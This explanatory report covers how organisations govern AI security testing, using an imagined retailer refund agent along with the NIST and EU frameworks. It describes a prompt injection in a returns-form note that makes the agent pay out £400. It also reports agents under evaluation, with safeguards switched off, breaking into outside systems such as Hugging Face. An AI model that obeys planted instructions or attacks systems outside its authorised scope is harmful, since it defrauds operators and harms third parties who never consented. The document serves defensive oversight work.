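# Accountability and oversight for AI security testing programmes

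## What an AI security testing programme is and who takes part

An AI security testing programme is the ongoing set of people, rules, budget and tools that an organisation uses to test AI systems against attack or misuse. Its testers try to make a system fail before someone hostile does. Each weakness or dangerous ability they record is called a *finding*. Most of the programme's work is producing findings, working out what they mean and getting somebody to act on them.

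Some large companies keep a permanent testing team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. People disagree about whether AI and cybersecurity testers belong together, and the chipmaker NVIDIA combines them, with data scientists and security specialists whose job is to attack systems on one team. Other organisations hire outside testers.

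Red teaming is older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American strategists kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using "red teams" to attack classified US computer systems, and the practice later spread to commercial cybersecurity. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, but AI developers adopted the method widely only from about 2022. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists, as one of the early studies, a 2022 exercise in which Ganguli and colleagues recruited crowdworkers as attackers. ChatGPT came out that November, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming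 event up to that time.

### The kinds of test

An AI product has two parts that fail in different ways. One is the model, which learned its behaviour from data. The other is the ordinary software around it: servers, databases, logins, and the tools the model can call.

Penetration testing covers the ordinary software in an AI system. Testers try, with permission, to break in as a criminal would. Microsoft's team did this to an AI application that processed videos and found that it relied on an outdated video-handling component, through which an attacker might have reached internal systems. The flaw had nothing to do with AI, and the engineers fixed it with long-established methods, installing a newer version of the component and cutting it off from the network.

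Red teaming is testing in which people or software act as an adversary to find weaknesses. An adversary can attack an AI product by manipulating the model's behaviour, without breaking into the servers or stealing a password. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant reads along with the rest of the inbox. Language models are bad at telling instructions from data, so the assistant may obey and show the user a malicious link.

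In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue for a wider definition of penetration, under which an attacker has penetrated an AI system if they induce behaviour that defeats one of its purposes. They require a realistic route of attack, a stated description of the attacker, and an objective that the behaviour violates. Under this definition, a chatbot that gets a fact wrong without an attacker inducing the error has a quality problem but has not been penetrated.

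Red teaming also differs from benchmarking, in which developers give many models the same fixed questions and compare the scores. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, an advantage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. In practice, people use the term "red teaming" loosely, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how automated methods have blurred the line with benchmarking. A buyer who hears that a vendor has "red teamed" its product should therefore ask what the testers did.

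A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how well it can carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common form, the capture-the-flag challenge. The model gets a fictional scenario, learns that secret information is stored on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it. Public versions of the model have filters that would block much of this, so evaluators often remove them to measure the model's full ability. The developer then uses the results to decide what safeguards the public version needs.

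The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, switches off the developers' filters for the same reason (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Its evaluators use "cyber ranges", simulated networks built to resemble real ones. These ranges go out of date quickly. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. Such a result also counts as a finding, even though it doesn't reveal a fault in the model.

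Finally, AI agents can do the testing themselves. An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human direction. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall. Nine of the eleven vulnerabilities it submitted were real, and some variants cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a human professional. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid. Current models are a good deal stronger than the 2025 models used in the study.

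In that study, a researcher watched the agents the whole time and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network for problems. No agent went out of scope.

### One test, from request to release

*Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) summarises guidance on security tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which divides the work into planning, execution and what comes afterwards. An imaginary case shows who does what.

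A retailer wants to put a customer-service agent on its website. The agent runs on a model rented from an outside company, the model developer. The agent can look up orders, answer questions about deliveries and pay refunds of up to £100. Larger refunds need a member of staff.

The request comes from the system owner, in this case the head of customer service. Her department will run the agent, and she would like it live before Christmas. She takes the request to the test lead, who manages the testing programme day to day.

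Together they settle the scope of the test. They write down objectives specific enough for the agent to fail, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend, because no test could answer a question as broad as "Is it safe?" The agent must never pay more than £100 without staff approval, and must never refund goods the customer has not sent back. They list the ways an outsider can influence the agent: the chat window, photographs of damaged goods, and the free-text note on the returns form. They assume an attacker with an ordinary customer account and no inside help. The test will run on a copy of the system with invented customers, a precaution Radack recommends.

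The plan then goes to the security chief, the senior manager in charge of protecting the company's systems, who approves it or sends it back. The model developer also has to agree, since the attacks will target its model. The parties put the limits, contacts and stop conditions into a written agreement called the rules of engagement. Sometimes a company doesn't tell its own IT staff about the test, to see how they react. In that case, Radack notes, upper management must know about the test and permit it.

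The retailer has hired an outside specialist firm to test the agent. The firm's staff put an instruction into the note on a returns form, which the agent reads when it handles the return. In 7 of 50 runs, the agent pays out £400 for goods that nobody has returned.

The tester writes this up. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would have the report cover who the attacker was supposed to be, the route, what the agent did, which objective it violated, the number of trials and the success rate, the likely damage and a suggested remedy. They also grade results:

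- *Confirmed penetration*: a realistic attack makes the system violate an objective, reliably enough to count. The £400 refund belongs here.
- *Conditional penetration*: the attack works only under particular settings or permissions.
- *Behavioural susceptibility*: the attacker can sway the system, but no objective has failed yet.
- *Non-security failure*: the system errs with no attacker involved, as when the agent misquotes a delivery date.
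- *No observed penetration*: these attacks failed, under these assumptions.

Because the report is also a recipe for fraud, the test lead restricts who can read it.

The testers do not fix the problem themselves. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. The retailer divides the work the same way. The system owner's engineers tell the agent to ignore instructions in customer notes, which helps somewhat. They also change the refund tool so that it rejects any payment above £100 without a code from staff, whatever the agent requests. The test lead warns the model developer, whose other customers may have the same weakness.

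Then the outside tester tries again, and the £100 limit holds every time. The agent could still fall for a smaller fraud, such as a £90 refund for shoes that were never returned, but it does not in 50 new runs. But an agent with a true failure rate of 6% would still pass all 50 runs about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 300 clean runs. The security chief asks for 300 runs, and the agent pays the fraudster in two of them.

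After the fix, a determined customer can still extract up to £100 in roughly one attempt out of 150. Whether to launch with this residual risk is a business decision, and in this company it belongs to the risk committee, a group of senior managers who weigh risks across the whole firm. The committee approves the launch with a cap on total daily refunds and a review after a month. The board of directors, which answers for the company as a whole, reads about the decision in a quarterly summary. The committee would have referred the decision to the board if the possible loss had been much larger. Other companies divide these roles differently, and in some it is hard to find anyone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

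In practice, programmes often fail after the report is delivered. Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation which does not track its findings, fix them and check the fixes is testing only for show.

### Why such tests are hard to govern

The retailer's managers had to base their decision on an uncertain failure rate. Seven failures in 50 runs is 14%, but given chance alone, that result is compatible with any true rate between about 7% and 26%. Other sources of variation are harder to quantify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome can change with the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate is specific to the session that produced it and may change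 if the test is repeated. They add that attacks irrelevant to the product, such as questions outside finance for a bank's chatbot, produce a misleading score. When a committee compares two products by their test reports, the differences may come from the testers rather than the products. The risk may still be high even if the testers find nothing, especially if they had little time or access.

Many findings also have no complete fix. Microsoft's engineers could replace the faulty video component, but no one can yet remove a language model's tendency to follow instructions that it finds in its input. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the available defences reduce this risk without eliminating it. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Defenders can make attacks more difficult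 by repeatedly attacking the system themselves and repairing the weaknesses they find. Because repairs rarely settle a finding completely, whoever governs the programme needs to ensure that someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reviews that decision as attackers improve.

Testers hold information and tools that others could misuse. Their files describe working attacks on live products. Microsoft's free testing software can automatically use models without safeguards to break through the safeguards of other models. In the university study, two existing agent tools refused the hacking task outright, but ARTEMIS, running on the same underlying models, never refused. Its developers have published it for defenders to use. Access to a powerful model with its filters off is even more sensitive. A testing programme therefore needs its own security, as well as limits on what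 its staff may do with their tools.

The last difficulty has little precedent in ordinary security work. A penetration tester signs an agreement and can go to prison for ignoring it, and the video application took no actions of its own while Microsoft's team examined it. An AI agent under test chooses its own steps, is not bound by such an agreement, and in a cyber evaluation is instructed to attack. In the summer of 2026, such tests reached real outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how models under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests in a contractor's environment, and AISI found that agents in its own test had targeted real people and organisations online. None of those outsiders had agreed to take part, which has made it urgent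 to settle who may authorise such a test, who can stop it and who answers for the result.

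## Who answers for the programme: accountability, responsibility and authority

A testing programme can only be accountable if someone is entitled to question it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, adopt much the same definition for AI.

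For a testing programme, accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain and justify an outcome and to bear any consequences. Bovens includes bad publicity and blocked decisions as well as punishments, and he requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, an account only provides information. An AI developer that publishes a frank description of a test that went wrong is being transparent. That is useful, but the developer is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the description and act on the answers. People also call an organisation accountable to praise it for behaving well. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue. A company can deserve that praise even if nobody has a duty to explain a test that went wrong.

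Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and people can share it or pass it on. When the retailer's security chief asked for 300 runs of the refund attack, the test lead gave the job to the outside firm, which gave it to a junior tester. If the tester stopped at 200, he or she would have failed to meet that responsibility, but the security chief would still have to explain to the risk committee why the committee nearly approved a launch on two-thirds of the evidence.

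Authority is the power to decide. A well-run programme records it as decision rights, which specify who may approve, pause, stop or restart a test, or accept a risk. For example, a night-shift engineer may be allowed to cut off the test network whenever something looks wrong. That engineer has authority over the test for a few hours but doesn't have to answer for the programme. Bovens similarly separates accountability from control. Orders and budgets direct what people do, mostly in advance, while accountability comes afterwards and requires people to explain their actions to a forum.

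Legal liability is what a court can impose. Suppose the testers typed a wrong address and took a florist's website offline. The florist might sue the retailer, and the court might hold the retailer liable without asking which manager signed the plan. If the florist never noticed, nobody would sue, but the security chief would still owe the risk committee an explanation.

Blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong. Accountability can lead to blame but often doesn't. When the security chief explained the fraud that still got past the repaired agent, the risk committee blamed nobody. Novelli and colleagues point out that someone can be accountable without being morally responsible, as in strict liability, where the law makes a party pay regardless of fault.

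### The responsibility chart

Organisations often divide these duties using a responsibility chart, or RACI matrix. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the *responsible* person does the work, the *accountable* person makes the final decision, those *consulted* give advice, and those *informed* hear about progress or the outcome. They propose that AI red teams use the chart for approving scope, arranging fail-safes and handing over incidents. By convention, each task has only one accountable party.

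The chart joins authority to accountability on purpose, since the person who decides is the person who answers. It has no column for the forum, though. An organisation can repair this by writing beside each accountable name who will do the questioning. For the retailer, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable, and to whom | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
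| Approve the scope | Test lead | Security chief, to the risk committee | System owner, model developer, lawyers | Outside testers |
| Switch off safeguards for a test | Engineers running the test copy | Security chief, to the risk committee | Model developer (must consent), test lead | On-call staff |
| Stop a test | Anyone watching it | Test lead, to the security chief | Nobody | Security chief, system owner and model developer, at once |
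| Rate a finding | Outside tester | Test lead, to the security chief | System owner's engineers | Risk committee, model developer |
| Accept residual risk | System owner, who makes the case | Chair of the risk committee, to the board | Security chief, test lead | Staff who will run the agent |
| Publish results | Test lead | Security chief, to the risk committee | Lawyers, model developer, outside testers | Board |

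The system owner is not accountable for any of the six rows in the table. She wants the agent live before Christmas, so someone else should decide how serious a finding is. She is accountable for repairs, which the table omits but could usefully include. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists clear accountability for remediation as part of what a demanding red-team exercise needs. The table names the committee's chair rather than the whole committee because members could otherwise each leave the responsibility to the others.

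The "consulted" cell in the row for stopping a test is empty because consultation could delay the stop. A late stop may cause someone outside the programme to lose their data, which is worse than losing a few hours of testing to an unnecessary stop. The security chief should decide separately whether to restart the test.

The responsibility chart can't bind another company. Some of the safeguards belong to the model developer, so if the developer refuses to act, the programme can't overrule it. The chart also goes out of date when someone resigns. The job titles need names and deputies next to them, including someone who is available overnight.

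### Where an AI red team belongs

The chart covers individual decisions. For the organisation as a whole, many companies use the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). First-line roles deliver products and services and manage the risks that come with them. Second-line roles, such as risk management and compliance, provide expertise, and they monitor and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, examines how well the company governs itself and manages risk, and answers to the governing body, usually the board. The lines are types of role, so one team can fill two of them.

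An AI red team that attacks other people's products belongs mainly in the second line, where the 2020 edition of the model puts both testing and information security. If the team also builds filters or repairs what it breaks, it takes on first-line work. It is not a third line, even if its methods are hostile, because the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Handing the red team to internal audit wouldn't help either, because auditors decline to give assurance on an activity that they run or have recently run, so the company would lose the people who could check the team.

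The IIA replaced this edition on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* (2026), and kept the three lines. Marks (2026), in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, complains that the new description of the second line is so broad that almost any expert in the company fits it. He notes that information security both operates controls and advises other people on theirs, which puts it in two lines at once. He wonders what decision by a board or senior management the model would change.

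An AI red team is second line for the product's risks, but its tests also create risks, and under the three lines model whoever operates an activity owns its risks. When a capability evaluation reaches a third party's server, the evaluators are the first line for that harm, so someone else needs to monitor and challenge them. A company that labels its red team only as "second line" may never notice that nobody has this job.

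*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new text also calls for enough organisational separation between the first and second lines for the second to spot patterns and emerging risks. How separate a red team is depends largely on who it reports to.

Suppose the retailer builds its own testing team and puts it under the head of product. The testers hear about new features early, and an engineer nearby can fix a flaw the same afternoon. But the head of product decides both the testers' pay and the launch date. Any finding that threatens the date has to go through the head of product, who before long is both rating findings and accepting the residual risk.

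A testing team that reports to the security chief works with colleagues who know how to run an authorised attack and what to do when one goes wrong. It may also pick up their habits and spend its time on servers and passwords when the real weakness is a chatbot that customers can persuade to break its rules. The security chief also runs some of the controls being tested, so a serious finding may amount to criticism of the team's own manager.

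A chief risk officer has no product to launch and may report directly to the board, but the risk office can be too distant from engineering. Testers there can wait weeks for access to a system and then write reports that no engineer feels bound to act on, unless the company has put their right of access and a deadline for replies in writing. A risk office that runs dangerous evaluations also can't credibly challenge them. It is probably better for security to run those tests and for the risk office to question them, with someone outside security rating any finding about security's own controls.

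### How the European Code divides the work

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a more detailed division of responsibility. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety and security chapter covers *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

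Measure 8.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out four responsibilities. A company can allocate them as suits its structure, but it gets the benefit of a presumption that it has satisfied the measure if it follows this pattern, as appropriate to the risks of its models:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
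| Ownership | Managing the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk management, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A suitable party, such as the head of internal audit, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

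These are recognisably the board and the three lines. The third row matters most for a red team, because under it the executive for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A developer whose evaluators all report to the head of research would struggle to fit this pattern and would have to justify its own arrangement. The terms are looser for small and medium-sized companies, where one board member can do most of the overseeing and the ban on combining the two jobs does not appear.

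The evaluation organisation METR includes the Code's headings on responsibility in its template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). But Measure 8.1 uses the word "responsibility" throughout, and several executives may share ownership of risk, so a company could follow the measure fully and still have no single person who answers for its testing.

### One named executive per programme

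Whether it should have such a person is open to argument. The case in favour goes like this:

1. A testing programme can harm outsiders, and companies release products on the strength of its results. Somebody should have to explain how the company runs it.
2. A forum can question only an actor that it can identify.
3. Many people contribute to a test, often in more than one company. Unless they settle the matter beforehand, each can point to someone else, often truthfully.
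4. A person who knows in advance that they will have to explain the outcome asks harder questions before the test begins.
5. That person needs the power to fund, delay and stop tests across several departments, and only an executive has it.
6. If two executives answer for the same programme, the trouble in premise 3 comes back on a smaller scale.

Therefore each programme should have one named executive who answers for it.

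Premise 3 is what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. Committees draft a rule, their members leave, and by the time anyone finds out that the rule doesn't work, nobody who wrote it is still there. Bovens calls the result "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Novelli and colleagues add that when responsibility is spread across many people, each may feel no obligation to prevent the harm.

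Most of the practical benefit depends on premise 4, which is a claim about how people behave. Bovens expects officials who foresee a bad verdict to adjust their plans. That sounds right, but he argues for it without measuring it. Premise 6 looks the weakest, because two executives with separate halves of a programme might manage well. But someone would still have to answer for anything neither half covers, and that person is in effect the single executive.

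One objection is that premise 3 undermines the conclusion. If a test is the work of forty people, it has no single author, and it seems unjust to punish one executive for a colleague's typing error. Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as the actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge individuals by what each did. Judging individuals is fairer than starting at the top. Starting at the top is practical, but Bovens warns that the penalty may then have little to do with what the person at the top did.

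A company can use both. The executive first gives the account, because the forum needs someone who can tell the whole story. The consequences then depend on each person's part in what happened. If a tester mistypes an address, the executive answers for the lack of a check.

A company can also create a scapegoat by giving the title to someone who has no budget and no power to stop a test, then dismissing that person when something goes wrong. Premise 5 rules this out in principle. Novelli and colleagues treat accountability as a counterweight to delegated power, and someone to whom the company has delegated no power has little to account for. Measure 8.2 of the Code says that people with responsibilities for systemic risk should receive staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't list the power to stop a test, which every company should add. A board member who suspects this problem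 can ask when the executive last delayed or stopped a test, and what happened to the executive afterwards. If only the chief executive can stop a test, the company should name the chief executive as the accountable person.

The objection that blame discourages reporting is harder to answer. Companies often learn of a near miss only because a tester mentions it, and testers will mention fewer if they expect to lose their job or their boss to lose a bonus. The Code's Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as internal channels that staff use and anonymous surveys in which they feel comfortable raising concerns. It also includes a promise not to retaliate, but this covers people who take information about systemic risk to the authorities, so it does little for a tester who wants to tell a manager about a badly configured network. A general whistleblower policy, which the US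 standards institute NIST suggests, could cover more cases.

A board can also judge the executive more harshly for problems she never heard about than for those she reported, which gives her a reason to want to hear bad news. She may still prefer not to pass it on to her superiors. Testers therefore need a way to report directly to the risk office or internal audit. Without one, naming an executive could leave the company knowing less about its own tests than before.

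### Contractors and AI testers

The argument so far assumes one company and human testers. Suppose instead that a model developer hires a contractor to measure how well a new model can hack. The developer supplies the model with its safeguards off, and the contractor runs the tests on its own machines. One night the model gets into a dentist's booking system. The developer's staff believed that the contractor had closed off the network, and the contractor's staff believed that the developer was watching the logs. (Anthropic's contractor case in 2026 was a real failure of this general kind.)

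Each company may have a named executive, but each executive can still refer the dentist to the other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which treats AI red teaming as a branch of the older cybersecurity practice, reports that AI red teams often lack explicit accountability mechanisms. It proposes mutual accountability, with duties set out for both the host organisation and the red team. That would help the developer and the contractor deal with each other, but the dentist is not a party to their agreement.

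The programme is the developer's, because the developer wanted the results, chose the contractor and handed over a model without safeguards. Delegating the testing doesn't remove its duty to explain why the testing happened in this way. So the developer's executive should answer to the dentist, whatever a court later decides about who pays. The contractor's executive answers for the network, to the developer under the contract and to the contractor's own board. Both companies need the power to stop the test, since the contractor can unplug the machines and the developer can cut off the model. The single-executive rule still works here because one company is plainly the client. Two developers running a joint programme would have to choose an executive before they started.

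Suppose a bank lets an AI agent test its systems overnight, unsupervised, and the agent attacks a server that belongs to the bank's payroll supplier. The chart's "responsible" column should name the person who set the agent running, even though the agent did the work. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) starts from the assumption that only humans can be responsible agents. Even without that assumption, the agent is hard to fit into Bovens's definition of an accountable actor. It can produce reasons for the attack, but the bank has no way to make it bear consequences, since switching it off is only a repair.

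Somebody chose to let the agent run unattended, and the bank's executive answers for that choice even if she turns out to deserve no blame. She will probably object that nobody could have predicted the attack, and she may be right. Novelli and colleagues observe that opaque and unpredictable AI systems make it hard to trace a harm to anybody's choice, much as the involvement of many people does. She will need better records than she would for a human tester, whom she could question, because the agent's own explanation may be wrong. She also needs someone supervising the agent who can intervene, as the researchers had in the university study of AI agents.

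### Testing the accountability boundaries

A company could find gaps like these before a test exposes them. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes looking for them as part of "strategic red teaming", in which an independent team attacks the assumptions behind a board's plans for AI. In accountability-boundary testing, one of its six components, the team collects responsibility charts, decision logs, the roles of suppliers and the design of human oversight. It then traces who can explain, intervene, override, approve and remedy, maps who owns what, and records a finding wherever ownership is unresolved.

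Janssen designed this map for corporate strategy, but it transfers easily to a testing programme. In the dentist's case, the contractor could explain the network, and only the developer could explain the model's settings. Either company could intervene. The developer had approved the work and could override the contractor by withdrawing the model. The map would have a blank under "remedy", because neither company had assigned anyone to call the dentist.

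He also grades the evidence for each assumption. He labels a statement "asserted" if it lacks enough support and "tested" if a simulation or an audit supports it, and he treats missing evidence as a finding in itself. A responsibility chart alone rates low on this scale. The claim that the night engineer can stop a test becomes "tested" when somebody phones the engineer at night and times how long the stop takes.

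The method does not yet have such evidence. Janssen is its sole author, writing from his own firm, Apparens, and he says the model is a design that nobody has tested across organisations. He suggests four ways to start testing it: apply it to past failures, compare boards' decisions with and without it, check whether independent reviewers give the same grades, and try it on a live decision. The incidents of summer 2026 would suit the first test. Reviewers should draw their maps before they read what went wrong, because the gap is easy to find once they know where it was.

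## What AI risk frameworks ask of governance

A company doesn't have to invent the governance of its testing from nothing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, often shortened to AI RMF, which Congress directed it to write in a 2020 law. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's overview page, dates version 1.0 to 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST intends it for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). It sorts the work into four functions:

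- *Govern* covers policies, roles, training and culture. The retailer's responsibility chart belongs here.
- *Map* establishes what a system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm. The retailer did this when it listed the ways an outsider could influence its refund agent.
- *Measure* covers testing and analysis, including the attacks on the returns form.
- *Manage* covers what the organisation does about the results, such as the decision to launch with a cap on daily refunds.

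NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks these functions into 72 numbered items, 19 of them under Govern. Each item describes a result, such as clear and documented roles, and the organisation works out how to achieve it. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users choose among them. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests ways of achieving each result.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft successor to the 2023 text for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST (2026) also used in November in a draft guide to attacks on AI agents. The new framework keeps the four functions. In July 2025, the White House had asked for a revision that removed references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That request is relevant to Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps to Measure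 2.12, on environmental impact, but not to any of the testing items discussed below. The item numbers here come from version 1.0, which remains the finished text. A company that cites them in its own policies should include the version, because the numbering could change.

### The Govern items that bear on testing

Under Govern 1.5, an organisation plans ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management, defines who does what, and decides how often to hold the review. NIST sets no interval, so a company could schedule reviews of its testing programme ten years apart and still have defined a frequency. A change to the product is often a better trigger for review than a scheduled date. Srivastava and colleagues argue that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when the structure of the application under test changes. For example, tests run last month are out of date if the retailer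 has since given its agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses.

Govern 2.1 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication that are clear to people throughout the organisation. A responsibility chart can document all the roles and still leave an engineer on the night shift unsure whom to phone. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on this function, also suggests separating the management of AI development from the management of testing, for example by having testers report through the risk function or directly to executives. An organisation whose testing team reports to the head of product is not following that advice.

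Govern 2.2 covers training for an organisation's "personnel and partners", so it includes contractors. NIST suggests different training for people who do technical work and people who oversee it. A member of the retailer's risk committee needs to understand how little 50 clean runs prove, while a tester needs to know what the test is allowed to touch. Under Govern 2.2, the Playbook also suggests that organisations define how people can escalate concerns along chains of accountability inside and outside the company.

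Under NIST's Govern 2.3, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". The wording is collective, so a company can comply without naming one accountable executive. However, NIST notes that some organisations give a designated officer the authority, staff and money for the job.

The wording of Govern 2.3 also leaves out evaluation. A developer may never deploy the version of a model that it tests with safeguards off, and it is debatable whether the test counts as development. Yet tests of this kind reached outside systems in the summer of 2026. Govern 4.2 does include evaluation, as it has teams document the risks of the AI technology they "design, develop, deploy, evaluate, and use". Read literally, the framework would let a team document the risks of a test without any executive deciding to accept them. A developer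 can close this gap by adding the word "evaluation" to its own version of 2.3.

Govern 4.3 calls for practices that enable organisations to test AI, identify incidents and share information. NIST warns that without consistent testing policies, people may bypass or ignore risk management. It suggests rules for documenting the response to an incident and for disclosing incidents publicly, including to bodies such as the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures. Under Govern 4.1, the Playbook prompts organisations to document how operators report near misses, which matter as much as incidents in a testing programme. If a model tries to reach a forbidden address and fails to connect, nobody is harmed, but whoever supervises the test needs to know before the next run.

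The last two items concern third parties. Govern 6.1 calls for policies on the risks they bring, including infringement of a third party's rights. Govern 6.2 calls for contingency plans in case high-risk data or AI systems from a third party fail. Both are relevant to the retailer because it rents its model. The Playbook's suggestions are mostly about using other people's technology. It recommends testing the technology thoroughly, learning about its training data and limitations, and getting clear instructions.

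NIST's subcategories 6.1 and 6.2 are less useful to a model developer that hires a testing contractor, because the contractor supplies the test environment while the AI system that might cause harm is the developer's own. The dentist in the earlier example, whose booking system the model entered, is a third party with rights, so a generous reading of 6.1 covers the dentist. But 6.2 applies to third-party data and AI systems, and a contractor's poorly isolated network is neither, so the developer would have to write a contingency plan for it without the framework calling for one.

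### Why Govern depends on Measure

A risk committee with full authority over a launch can still make a bad decision if the test results are wrong. Three items under Measure provide most of the protection against this.

Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, so an engineer from another team would qualify. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter, is more demanding and suggests checking whether testers have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether the testing process gives anyone an incentive to find risks. The retailer could ask the same questions about its outside firm. If the head of customer service decides whether to renew the firm's contract, reporting many serious findings may not be in the firm's interest.

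Under Measure 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience "as identified in the map function", so the result depends on that earlier work. If the retailer had not listed the note on the returns form as a route of attack, it could have tested everything on its list, satisfied 2.7 and still missed the £400 refund.

Red teaming is an obvious method for 2.7, but US agencies define it in different ways. The NIST Playbook describes red teams as outside experts or staff who are independent of the people building the system. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation, which would exclude even an independent in-house team. NIST defines it in the glossary of another evaluation document as a level of testing that involves "adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers". That seems to exclude an automated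 attacker such as ARTEMIS, the agent system from the university study. A company that reports a red-team exercise under 2.7 should therefore state who or what carried out the attacks.

Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates its own testing methods and documents how well they work. In its explanation of the item, which the compliance site myctrl.tools reproduces, NIST warns that measurements can be oversimplified or gamed, and that people may come to rely on them in unexpected ways. Srivastava and colleagues describe evaluating a red-team exercise by counting how often it labels a harmless response as a successful attack and how often it misses a real one. Suppose an automated scorer reads 1,000 conversations and reports 20 leaks, and a person who rereads 200 of the other 980 finds two more. If that sample is typical, the scorer missed about ten leaks, and the committee has been discussing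 a leak rate of 2% when the true rate is nearer 3%.

### Red teaming in the Generative AI Profile

NIST finished the framework two months after ChatGPT came out. In July 2024 it added the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images or code. In April 2026 it published a concept note for another profile, this one for operators of critical infrastructure.

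The Generative AI Profile is more specific about red teaming than the framework is. It suggests regular adversarial testing, and its Measure 2.7 lists attacks a red team could try, including prompt injection (the hidden-instruction attack described earlier), tampering with training data, and misusing the system to attack other systems. Its privacy item suggests using red teams to check whether a system reveals personal or confidential information.

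In an appendix on who should do red-teaming, NIST notes that large groups of ordinary users can expose problems in everyday use, specialists know a field such as medicine or cybersecurity, and AI systems working alongside people can make an exercise cheaper. NIST also advises analysing red-team results further before using them in governance decisions. The retailer's security chief did this by asking for 300 runs.

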